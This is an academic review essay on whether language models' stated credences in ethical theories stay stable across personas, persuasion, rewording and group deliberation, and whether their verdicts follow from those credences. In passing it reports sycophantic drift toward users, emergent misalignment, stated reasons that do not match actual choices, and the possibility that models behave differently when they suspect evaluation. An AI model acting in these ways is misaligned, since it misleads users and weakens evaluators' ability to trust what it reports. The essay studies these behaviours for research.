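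Sometimes an added instruction changes the question. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models and found that their scores on ethics changed significantly when the question included the words "according to Christianity". A model can report what Christians believe about divorce without agreeing with it, so comparing its answers with and without those words is a poor test of consistency.

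### The model's credence or the character's?

Suppose a model states a credence of 0.65 in utilitarianism, but 0.35 when it plays a hospice chaplain. Research on factual beliefs suggests that the second figure probably describes the chaplain's view and that the model's own view hasn't changed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied models playing characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as Aristotle, who thought that the sun goes round the earth. Prompting a model to play such a character changed what it said but had little effect on the results of probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

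Ordinary fine-tuning on examples also left the internal picture largely unchanged, but a method for training a character into the model shifted it somewhat. The largest shift came with emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other areas. A persona that a company trains into its model may therefore be better evidence of the model's own beliefs than one set in a system prompt.

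This method is hard to extend to ethical theories. A probe trained on facts might give a reading for "utilitarianism is true", but nobody could tell whether the reading was right, because there is no agreed answer.

A simpler test would use three prompts. The first asks the model for its credence in character, the second keeps the persona but asks the model to set the role aside, and the third has no persona. If the answers are 0.35, 0.65 and 0.65, the persona has changed only the character's credence. If the second answer is 0.5 instead, the persona has also changed what the model reports as its own view, without giving it any reason to change. In the deathbed case, the lie would score −1 at a credence of 0.5, instead of +0.5 at 0.65, so the verdict would change.

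Another test is how a credence responds to new information. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave open models the same factual belief in several ways, such as showing them a record of outcomes or stating the rate. After the same 16 new observations, beliefs that had looked identical moved by different amounts. In models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, a stated summary of 64 observations carried up to five times the weight of the full record. Similarly, a credence of 0.65 that a model copied from its instructions might hardly change when the model meets a strong new argument, while one it reached by weighing arguments might change a lot.

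What a character says about itself may not predict what it does, either. *ANIMASK* (2026) placed model-played characters in simulated stories, interviewed them, and removed the persona at each decision to see what the model would have chosen without it. The interviews confirmed that the personas were still present, but how well a character did in the interview didn't predict how far its persona changed its choices. Personas do clearly affect what models write. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier picked the right persona out of 43 for 32.6% of online posts, compared with 2.3% by chance. But a model playing a chaplain may talk like a deontologist and still make much the same decisions as it would without the persona.

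The distinction between the model's credences and the character's matters most to the developer, who has to decide what the persona is for. The model should use the chaplain's credences if the hospice wants a chaplain's moral judgement, and the change is then not a fault, but it should keep its own credences if the hospice wants only a chaplain's manner.

### Ten rounds of argument

Long conversations can change a model's answers even when nobody has given it a role. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. Some questions came from 39 moral principles taken from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. Others were requests that raised safety concerns, which one model was willing to help with and another refused. In the debate condition, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion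 condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other.

In two further conditions, models read long texts or researched a subject on the web. These conditions used political questions, such as gun control, instead of moral dilemmas. Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by asking the models what they would do, or by giving them a task and recording which tools they chose. Each cell below gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of behaviours that changed.

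| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
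| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5's figures combine moral dilemmas with safety requests. A model that refuses a request and later agrees to it may have decided that the request is harmless, without changing which ethical theory it favours. The figures also count changes between two options, so they don't show how far a model moved. When Geng and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, debate moved GPT-5 by 29.2 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4 by 19.1.

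These shifts followed arguments, so some of them may have been reasonable. But the persuader always argued against the model's first answer, so the model was given a one-sided selection of arguments and should have allowed for that. A model that switches to the persuader's side 73% of the time is probably giving too much weight to the arguments it was given and too little to those that could have been made for the other side.

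GPT-5 changed most of its answers whichever type of argument the persuader used, with rates between 61% and 73% across information, values, social norms, empathy and the opinions of prominent people. Claude Sonnet 4 changed fewer, 29.3% after appeals to empathy and 15.1% after appeals to prominent people. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

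Reading had a smaller effect than persuasion on the four models that did both. For texts by conservative authors, the effect grew as the models read more, up to 80,000 tokens. For texts by progressive authors, any change tended to come early. A long political book contains arguments and facts, so the models had some evidence for these changes, but that evidence was one-sided. Most models changed fewer stated beliefs when they did their own research, perhaps because they found a wider range of views.

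The forum post *do language models have consistent moral views* describes milder examples of models responding to arguments in a small set of tests. A Qwen model tended to reverse its position after stronger, better-structured arguments, and a Llama model reversed its verdict in one case after an argument about dignity. A Mistral model was the most stable of the three because it never changed its position, but a model that no argument can persuade isn't reasoning well under moral uncertainty either.

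### Following the user, or an invented past answer

One way to tell whether arguments or social pressure moved a model is to have users take opposite sides of the same question. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) did this with simulated users, ten topics and ten models. In a sample of 300 five-turn conversations, 31.5% of the models' verdicts were the same at the end as at the start. In 44% of the conversations where the user took a side, the model's verdict differed from the user's at the start but matched it at the end.

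Many of these models had started out neutral, and they moved to agreement with a claim about as often as to disagreement (76 times and 63), depending largely on the user. A move from neutral to a mild opinion is less worrying than a full reversal, but if two users can lead the same model to opposite conclusions, its final credence is better evidence about the user than about the theories.

Conversation doesn't always push models towards the other speaker. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) had models debate each other and fill in the same questionnaire after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutrality whichever side the researchers assigned them, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level. This is mildly encouraging, because part of the drift may come from models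 dropping their assigned roles and returning to their usual views.

*Beyond Sycophancy*, a newer experiment, comes closest to showing a change without new evidence. Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. In one study, they asked again after adding a line that misstated the model's previous answer. In other versions, the prompt attributed the same position to the user or another AI. A position generally influenced the models more when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement.

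The added line contained no argument and no new fact about the case. Even a real earlier answer would have been poor evidence, because the same model would have given it with the same information. The result therefore supports the premise that credences may change for no good reason, although the study measured verdicts rather than credences. It also suggests that a model might look consistent within a conversation but differ between conversations. If an accident of wording leads a model to state a credence of 0.55 early in a conversation, it may repeat 0.55 for the rest of that conversation and state 0.65 in the next one.

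In another study, Wang and Koch gave the models real arguments for positions at different distances from their first answer. When the argument recommended an answer up to two points away, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap, but at four points or more they closed only 7% to 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved towards the exact answer recommended in 157 trials at those larger distances. Weaker arguments did not seem to explain the difference, because controlling for persuasiveness and clarity changed the result only slightly.

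A user could perhaps overcome this resistance by arguing in small steps. In a model that used credences, each step might look harmless until one crossed a threshold. The four models that answered factual questions under the same pressure mostly did not show this pattern, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards the wrong answers at all. This fits the earlier suggestion that credences in ethical theories might be less stable than factual beliefs because facts constrain them less.

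### Copies of a model deliberating together

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a problem before answering. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, each working alone and in groups of two or three copies. The copies in a group talked for six rounds and tried to agree. They rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for the greater good.

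Deliberation made the models more willing to approve of harming one person directly to save several, as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge. In these dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale rose by a factor of about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was less direct, as when someone flips a switch. Gemma 3 showed the largest increase, while GPT-4.1's was significant only in groups of three.

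Human groups also become more utilitarian when they deliberate, which earlier research attributes to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found other patterns in the models, with some becoming less sensitive to moral norms and others more impartial between strangers and familiar people. A change in how the model rates the options could produce either pattern without a higher credence in utilitarianism.

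How to classify this shift is unclear. Nobody told the copies to favour utilitarianism, but the instruction to reach agreement may have affected them. The copies had no facts that a single copy lacked, though together they may have found arguments that it would have missed. It would be useful to compare them with a single model that reconsidered its answer six times. If that model became equally utilitarian, the cause would be longer reflection rather than the group.

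Agreement among copies is also weak evidence, because they share training and are likely to make the same mistakes. The models in Wang and Koch's third study did not seem to allow for this. Each faced three copies of itself that the researchers had told what to argue. The more capable models resisted a majority if at least one copy agreed with them, but gave in when all three disagreed.

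## Do a model's verdicts follow from the credences it states?

Suppose a model always states a credence of 0.65 in utilitarianism, but when a family asks it the deathbed question, it recommends the comforting lie under one wording and the truth under another. This could happen if the model states a credence because the prompt asks for one, then reaches its verdict without using it. Steadier credences would not make such a model's verdicts more consistent, and if its credences did change with the wording, that would not explain why its verdicts changed.

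A developer can guarantee that verdicts follow from the model's credences by having a program calculate them from those credences and the model's ratings. This is less certain when the model reasons to a verdict in prose, as a chatbot normally would. Nobody seems to have tested whether such verdicts follow from credences in ethical theories, but researchers have run similar tests with the probabilities of ordinary events.

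### Stated probabilities and actual choices

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes an experiment in which models stated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the information behind the choice, knowing the choice as well should not help predict whether the patient had the condition. Among patients given a probability of 0.3, for example, those the model diagnosed should be ill no more often than the rest. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, knowing the choice did improve the prediction. It reduced the error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so the gap was small for the stronger model.

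The choices mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. This pattern was clear in nine of the 16 combinations, too weak to be sure of in six and absent in one. A researcher could run this second test on ethical theories by checking whether models with a higher stated credence in utilitarianism more often choose what utilitarianism favours. The first test can't be adapted this way, because it relies on knowing which patients were really ill, and nobody has a way to check whether utilitarianism is true.

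*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a decision can go wrong. In one of its cases, a student has failed every course so far and may drop out. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 0.09. The model estimates this probability from the evidence alone, then again alongside its decision. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the stakes have distorted its belief. If the decision doesn't fit the second estimate, the model hasn't acted on its belief.

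Six small open models made both mistakes. Training them on their own estimates, paired with the decisions those estimates implied, made them much more coherent, often even on subjects and phrasings left out of the training. A model reasoning about ethics could make the same mistakes by lowering its credence in utilitarianism when it notices that utilitarianism recommends the lie, or by keeping its credence at 0.65 and ignoring that credence when it reaches a verdict.

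Stronger models do better at making decisions that follow from the probabilities they state. Smolin and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Terra switched between decisions close to the threshold its instructions implied, whether the prompt stated that threshold, gave the costs of errors or offered a bet. The researchers could also generally predict a model's decisions better from probabilities it stated after the same reasoning than after different reasoning. A credence from one conversation may therefore be a poorer guide to a verdict in another.

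The choices in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* are closer in form to moral ones, because the language models had to trade off several considerations. They chose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety, and then said which attribute had mattered most. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute the language model named matched the most influential one in the statistical model only 61% of the time.

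Some of these mismatches were near-ties between two attributes. When the statistical model and the language model identified different attributes, the researchers removed each one from the description in turn to see which mattered more. Removing the statistical model's attribute changed the choice in 59% of 314 cases, and removing the language model's changed it in 36%. The stated reasons had some connection with the choices but were often not the main influence.

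The models also scored the importance of each attribute from 0 to 1 in a fresh conversation, and the researchers added up the scores to get an implied choice. When they reordered or repeated the prompt, pairs of implied choices agreed 84% of the time, compared with 73% for direct choices. But the implied choices matched the statistical model's predictions only 74% of the time, compared with 87% for direct choices. Stated weights can therefore be more consistent than a model's choices without describing those choices well. A program that used the scores to make decisions would be more consistent than the model, but it would sometimes decide differently.

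### Reasons given before and after a verdict

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it can save only one of two groups. In some prompts they told the models to reason and then choose, and in others to choose and then explain. Another language model sorted the reasons into eight consequentialist kinds, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological kinds, such as treating everyone equally.

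| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of reasons minus deontological share | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Tendency to save the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues' averages support their conclusion that explanations given after a verdict tend to favour consequentialism, but not their conclusion that reasoning beforehand tends to favour deontology. The later explanations were about 62% consequentialist and 38% deontological. The reasons given first were nearly balanced, at about 53% consequentialist and 47% deontological (a difference of 0.052), so they were more deontological only in comparison with the later explanations.

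When the models reasoned first, their stated reasons became less consequentialist, but they saved the larger group more often, which is usually the consequentialist choice. Ambiguous labels may partly explain this. The study counts an appeal to the equal value of every life as deontological, but models that made this appeal more often also tended to save the larger group. Anyone who inferred credences from the stated reasons would have wrongly predicted that the models would save the larger group less often.

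The two kinds of reasoning came from separate runs, which often ended in different verdicts, so the study doesn't compare two accounts of the same decision. Samway and colleagues found that a model's reasons correlated more closely with its tendency to save the larger group when it gave them before its verdict. They note that this doesn't show the reasons caused the verdicts. The finding is still a good argument for asking for credences first, since a number written after the verdict can't have produced it.

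### When does the model make up its mind?

Credences written before a verdict don't necessarily affect it, because a model may settle on an answer long before it states one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports how the probabilities of four possible actions changed as a model wrote out its reasoning. At the start, the action it eventually took had an average probability of 0.34, little more than the 0.25 expected by chance. The most probable action then changed six times on average before the model settled, so the early reasoning probably affected the choice.

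But the model typically settled on an action between 39% and 61% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the action, so a substantial part of the reasoning came afterward. In 37% of decisions, it had settled before the text first mentioned an action as the choice. These were not moral decisions, and a model might settle earlier or later on a question about a dying patient.

When a credence appears late in the reasoning, the model might therefore have chosen it to fit the verdict. If a model has already decided to recommend the lie and then states a credence of 0.65 in utilitarianism, the calculation looks sound because 0.65 is above the threshold of 0.6. A reader can't tell whether the model used that number to reach its verdict. An experimenter could find out by changing 0.65 to 0.55 and letting the model continue. If the verdict depends on the credence, the model should now recommend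 telling the truth.

### Applying a theory the prompt names

Even a model that follows its credences has to work out what each theory recommends. *MoReBench* (2025) tests this with 30 scenarios for each of five ethical theories. Experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning under each theory, and a language model scored 14 models' reasoning against them. The average score was 65.9 out of 100 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for act utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for one form of contractarianism. Each theory had its own scenarios and criteria, so the scores may differ partly because some sets were harder than others.

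Scores varied far more between models than between theories. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and a large Qwen3 model scored 74.7. If a model that reasons badly about virtue ethics gives it a credence of 0.2, a fifth of the weight in its calculation goes to ratings that may have little to do with virtue ethics. The model would be mistaken but not necessarily inconsistent, because it might misapply the theory in the same way every time.

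Moral uncertainty also requires a model to weigh competing considerations, which the benchmark tests in its main set of 1,000 scenarios. In a summary of the results, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) report that models met over 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those for integrating considerations and making reasonable trade-offs. An explicit formula might help, since multiplying credences by ratings is much easier than weighing duties against outcomes in prose, but the model would still have to produce sensible ratings.

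These scores measure the models' reasoning, not their verdicts. Across models, the quality of the reasoning correlated with the quality of the final response at 0.47 with a correction for length and 0.21 without it, and with so few models either figure could be due to chance. For some commercial models, the benchmark could grade only a summary of the reasoning, because the companies don't release the full text. Handoko and colleagues warn that a summary can hide illogical steps, and that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A credence that appears in a summary may have played a different part in the original reasoning, or no part at all.

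### Contradictions within one theory

Restricting a model to deontology amounts to giving deontology a credence of 1. Any contradictions it still produces can't come from a change in credence, so they would show how much inconsistency remains when credences are fixed. *Incoherent by Design?*, by Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, comes closest to testing this.

The study used four scenarios and three theories, with three prompts for each combination, or 36 in all. In one scenario, a woman with dementia asks every morning for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Three small open models each answered every prompt once, which gave 36 pairs of answers to compare for each theory.

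| Theory | Pairs in conflict | Share | Average the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 | 25% | 25% |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 | 19% | 22% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 | 8% | 14% |

The last two averages don't match the study's results for each scenario, which give the lower shares in the third column. The headline figure of 78% is the rate for the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. In two of the four scenarios, no pair of deontological answers conflicted.

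The prompts in a set can contain arguments for opposite acts. In one deontological prompt, the objection is that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, it is that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with the question of whether "this" is morally correct, but "this" is the lie in one prompt and the truth in the other. A model that agreed with whichever argument it had just read would contradict itself, but this would show a weakness for one-sided arguments rather than sensitivity to wording.

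Some of the study's example conflicts are not contradictions. Llama answered one dementia prompt by saying that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and another by saying that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. The study flags the pair because the two conditions are not "semantically identical", but the two statements can both be true, so they don't contradict each other. In both answers, Llama also treats the lie as possibly compassionate.

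A conflict the study found between two of Llama's utilitarian answers is also doubtful. In the scenario, a library system can fund either its busiest branches or its smaller ones. Llama said in one answer that funding the smaller branches was right. In the other, it said that favouring the busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable" from a utilitarian perspective, but ended by preferring equal access. Both answers favoured much the same policy, but when the study translated them into formal logic, it counted a view that Llama had mentioned and then moved away from as a conflict.

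If every answer were a plain yes or no to the same act, three answers could produce only zero or two conflicting pairs, because either all three would agree or one would differ from the other two. But of the 12 combinations of theory, scenario and model with any conflict, 7 had one or three conflicting pairs. Many of the answers must therefore have been undecided or have conflicted over something other than the verdict.

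The prompts also suggested a theory without naming it, to avoid steering the models with a label, so the models may not have adopted it. For example, Llama's first answer about the library was supposed to be utilitarian, but it appealed to social justice and the inherent value of each person's access to information. Nokhiz and colleagues also don't describe running the same prompt more than once, so we can't tell how many conflicts would have appeared with identical wording. The study makes it plausible that models apply a theory inconsistently, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how often they do.

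### An experiment to separate relocation from improvement

A better test would hold the credences fixed while the context changes. The experimenter would choose cases on which the theories disagree, and two contexts with no morally relevant difference, such as a question and its paraphrase. The test would have three parts, each run in fresh conversations.

1. Ask the model for a direct verdict in each context, and count the cases where the two verdicts differ.
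2. Ask it in each context to state its credences, rate the options under each theory and reach a verdict by maximising expected choiceworthiness. Count the differences again.
3. Put the credences from the first context into the second, and let the model do the rest as before. Count the cases where the verdict still differs from the one in the first context.

In the deathbed case, the verdict flips when the model's credence in utilitarianism falls from 0.65 in the first context to 0.55 in the second. If the experimenter carries 0.65 over into the second context and the model recommends the lie again, the change in credence caused the flip. But if the paraphrase also led the model to rate the lie 8 units worse than the truth under deontology, instead of 6, the lie scores 2.6 − 2.8 = −0.2 even with the old credence, and the verdict still flips.

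The table shows some possible results for 20 cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Flips in direct verdicts | Flips with explicit credences | Flips with credences carried over | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | Some improvement, much relocation |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | Complete relocation |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | Improvement, with no sign of relocation |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | The credences make no difference |

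In the top row, asking for explicit credences removed two of the eight flips. Carrying the credences over removed four more, so those four came from changes in the credences. The last two had another source, such as the ratings, the list of theories or the decision rule. Relocation would then account for four of the six flips that remained after the model began to use credences. A way of holding credences steady would be very useful in that case, but it would not help in the bottom row.

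These are net figures, so they don't show how many cases changed. Explicit credences might fix five of the original eight cases and unsettle three others, which also leaves six. The experimenter should therefore report what happened to each case.

Some flips also have two causes. Suppose the credence in utilitarianism falls from 0.65 to 0.62 and deontology's objection to the lie grows from 6 units to 7. Either change alone leaves the lie ahead, by 0.2 or 0.15, but together they put it behind by 0.18. Carrying over either the credences or the ratings would prevent this flip. The experimenter should try each, and count flips that either one prevents separately instead of attributing them all to the credences.

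### What the experiment would have to control for

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found with their Reddit stories that verdicts can differ between two runs of an identical prompt, so the last two flips in the example might be only noise. To check, the experimenter would have to run every condition several times in the same context and compare how often verdicts flip between contexts with how often they flip within one.

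Stated credences are noisy too. Yamin and colleagues calculate how large a gap to expect between one stated probability and the average of five earlier ones when the underlying belief hasn't changed. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected gap is

√(2/π) × √(0.05² + 0.05²/5) ≈ 0.044

An average difference of 0.04 between two contexts would then be no evidence that the wording had moved the credence.

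Working through credences also makes a model write more before it answers, and in the self-driving car dilemmas, reasoning first was enough to change many verdicts. The experiment therefore needs another condition in which the model reasons at similar length without mentioning credences. If flips also fall from eight to six in that condition, the improvement can't be attributed to the credences.

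A model may treat a number it reads in the prompt differently from one it produced itself. To test for this, the experimenter could also give the model back its own credences in the first context and check that the verdicts stay the same. The experimenter could also supply extreme credences, such as 0.95 in utilitarianism and then 0.05. If the verdicts on disputed cases hardly change, the model is ignoring the numbers, and the results of carrying them over mean little. Verdicts on cases where every theory agrees provide another check, because no change in credence should flip them.

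The form of the question has to stay the same throughout, because asking for an explanation before the verdict can change the verdict, as it did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. The experimenter should therefore compare two direct verdicts or two credence-based ones, but never one of each. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes "Is it right to report?" from "Do you report?", since a model may judge an act right and still say it would not do it. A calculation of choiceworthiness concerns what is right, so the direct question should also ask what is right.

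Models also need a way to decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends" instead of picking one of the two options in each moral dilemma, and reports how often they do. Without a separate count of these answers, a model could seem to become more consistent just by giving fewer verdicts.

Models that suspect a test are harder to deal with. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that a model could hide its usual behaviour from evaluators, especially in dilemmas like the trolley problem. If one context looks more like a test than the other, verdicts could flip because of suspicion rather than the paraphrase. Few people ask a chatbot for its numerical credence in utilitarianism, so prompts that mention credences are the most likely to arouse suspicion, and the model might answer them more carefully than it would in ordinary use. The experimenter could reduce this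 risk by making the requests realistic and putting the instructions about credences in a system prompt that a hospital might plausibly write. The experimenter could also compare runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

Finally, 20 cases are far too few, because a fall from eight flips to six could easily be chance. If about one case in five flipped under only one of the two methods (direct or credence-based), a study would need roughly 150 cases to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the flip rate from 40% to 30%.

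## Can a model's credences be held steady?

A model's credence in utilitarianism might fall from 0.65 to 0.55 when a family rewords its question. To prevent this, a developer can write credences of 0.65 and 0.35 into a separate program instead of asking the model for them. The program multiplies them by the ratings, adds up the results and returns a verdict, so no paraphrase or persona can change the credences. Developers can also let the model set the credences and try to make them steadier, or try to reduce the harm when they vary.

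### Setting the credences from outside

Kyle Bogosian's 2017 proposal for morally uncertain machines treats the choice between theories as a kind of vote, in which a theory's influence depends on its credence. In their *Editor's Introduction* to the journal issue containing the proposal, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge worry that people who disagree about ethical theories will also disagree about the credences. Bogosian replies that there will be some errors but there is no alternative. They answer that keeping a human involved in the decision is an alternative. They also suspect that a procedure for settling the claims of rival theories' supporters belongs more to politics than to ethics.

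The choice of weights matters little for consistency but a great deal for the advice people get. Takeshita and colleagues took equal weights from a survey of philosophers. If two theories score the comforting lie 4 and −6 relative to the truth, and virtue ethics scores it −3, equal weights give the lie (4 − 6 − 3)/3, or about −1.7, and the model tells the truth. A developer who put 0.65 on the first theory and 0.35 on the second would have it lie. Two hospitals using different weights could therefore give opposite advice about the same patient, even if each was perfectly consistent.

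Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, instead estimate credences and choiceworthiness from the public's choices. They redefine the credence in a theory as the share of the population that holds it. A statistical model sorts respondents into a few groups with different moral preferences, and estimates each group's size and how much the group values each option. The size serves as the credence and the valuation as the choiceworthiness, so a language model supplies neither. The method is also fast enough for decisions that a machine has to make in a fraction of a second.

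It still has the problem of comparing units. The standard version of the statistical model measures preferences against the randomness in people's choices, which it assumes is the same in every group. If one group picks the comforting lie 90% of the time, its estimated preference for lying is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units. If another picks the truth 99% of the time, its estimated preference for honesty is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 units. The second group may not care more than the first; its members may just have answered more carefully. But if they made up 35% of the population and the first group 65%, honesty would win by 1.61 to 1.43 after weighting each preference by group size.

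A designer can also avoid assigning numbers to theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning program that takes a ranking of theories from the people affected. Anything at stake under a higher-ranked theory takes priority over everything at stake under a lower one. In its main example, utilitarianism favours stealing insulin and an absolutist theory favours waiting, so the program's choice depends on which theory ranks higher. This method is very steady, but it ignores how much is at stake under the lower-ranked theory, much as My Favourite Theory does. If the two theories share a rank, the program needs another way to choose between them.

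Holding a model's credences steady does not fix how each ethical theory rates the options. *Normative Uncertainty and Societal Preferences* tests a voting rule on data from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars. The rule seems to work well on average, but the results depend heavily on how the designers formulate the ethical principles.

The wording of a single question can also matter, even when people assign the scores. In the parliament designed by Ouwerx and colleagues, language models score answers after reading examples that people have scored. Two of those examples are almost identical. The question in one is whether it is "okay" to break a promise if something more important comes up, while the other uses "alright" instead. The answer in both is that promises should always be kept. The "okay" version has scores of 1 for deontology, 0 for utilitarianism and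 0.8 for virtue ethics, while the "alright" version has 0.9, 0 and 0.6. With equal weights, the same answer gets 0.6 under the first wording and 0.5 under the second, so a rival answer with 0.55 would lose under "okay" and win under "alright".

Szabo and Modgil would object to fixed credences for a different reason, because they want an agent's credences to adapt to its circumstances. Most of their examples work at least as well if the ratings adapt instead of the credences. They also suggest, as future work, using structured dialogue and argument to gather richer ethical information than surveys provide. This suggestion points to the main weakness of fixed credences, which is that no argument can change them.

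In a hospital this may be an advantage, because a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on how well their son argues. If philosophers produce a powerful new argument, the developer can change the credences for every user at once. In a more ambitious design, the model would judge how strongly each argument in a conversation supports a theory, and the program would update the stored credence by Bayes' rule. But the model's judgement could then vary with the prompt, which would move the context-dependence again, from the credence to the weight given to the argument. Suppose the model decides under one wording that an argument should divide the odds on utilitarianism by 1.2, and under another that it should divide them by 1.5. The credence falls from 0.65 to 0.61 in the first case and to 0.55 in the second, and only the second fall crosses the threshold of 0.6.

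### Averaging over many prompts

A developer who wants to use the model's own credences can ask for them under many wordings and personas and average the answers. Suppose single answers follow a bell curve around 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their errors are independent. About 31% will fall below 0.6, so two single answers would lead to opposite verdicts on the deathbed question about 43% of the time. An average of 25 answers has a standard deviation of 0.1/√25, or 0.02, so two such averages would lead to opposite verdicts about 1% of the time.

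Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel, so it can't remove an error that all the prompts share. If every version of the question describes the lie as "deceiving a dying woman", and that phrase lowers the stated credence by 0.1, the average will settle at 0.55 however many versions there are. Averaging can only partly reduce errors that are partly shared. If half the variance in the answers came from something common to all the prompts, averaging 25 answers would reduce the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.072, and averaging a million would reduce it only to 0.071.

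The harm from a shared error depends on where the prompts come from. If the developer collects the answers in advance, in fresh conversations, a bias from the model's training will make the credence wrong but not unsteady, because every user gets the same average. This is another way of fixing the credence, with the model as the source of the number. If the program instead rewords the question 25 times in the middle of a conversation, every version comes with the same system prompt and earlier messages, so the average will be steady within that conversation but may differ in the next.

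With personas, the average also depends on which ones the developer includes. If a chaplain persona gives 0.35 and a consultant persona gives 0.65, the average is about 0.43 with three chaplains and one consultant, but about 0.58 with one chaplain and three consultants, and neither mixture is obviously right.

Experiments on small open models suggest that shared errors are a practical problem. Hwang and colleagues sampled each model's decision several times and measured how much rewording changed the proportion of samples choosing each option. In a Mistral model, value-laden retellings flipped 36.3% of decisions, almost always with a large change in the proportions. After a plain paraphrase, only 17.1% of decisions flipped with a change that large. The retellings were all slanted towards the option the model had first rejected, so averaging over more of them would not have removed the slant.

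Hwang and colleagues also tried to remove the slant by changing the model's internal activity. Their method, VALIGN, records this activity when a model is asked which values it bases its decisions on. When the model later judges a case, VALIGN adds the recorded pattern to its activity and subtracts the patterns that urgent or vivid descriptions tend to produce. It also instructs the model to step back from how the case is presented. Flips across all kinds of framing fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in a Llama model and from 32.3% to 21.1% in a Qwen model, but only from 21.9% to 18.2% in the Mistral model. Just telling the models to judge objectively raised flip rates to 51–53%, about the rate expected if they chose between two answers at random.

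These figures are for decisions, but a developer could apply the same method while a model states its credences. The method might then suppress the effect of arguments as well as slanted wording, because an argument for deontology and a description slanted towards duty may change the model's internal activity in similar ways. Plain averaging has a similar problem, since averages collected before the conversation exclude the user's arguments, while averages taken during it include the effects of everything else in the conversation too.

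### Acting only when a whole range agrees

The model could keep a range of credences instead of a single one, and give a verdict only if every credence in the range supports it. With a range of 0.55 to 0.65 for utilitarianism, the model would give no verdict on the lie to the dying patient, because the threshold of 0.6 falls inside the range. In a case with a threshold of 0.2, the whole range lies above it, so the model could recommend utilitarianism's option.

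The range itself may depend on the prompt. Suppose a paraphrase moves it from 0.55–0.65 to 0.50–0.60. The two wordings could give opposite verdicts only if a case's threshold were below the whole of one range and above the whole of the other, which is impossible while the ranges overlap. A range 0.1 wide therefore rules out reversals from any shift smaller than 0.1. The model can still reach a verdict under one wording and none under the other. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this shift causes that milder change in 10% of disputed cases, whereas with a single credence it would reverse the verdict in 5%.

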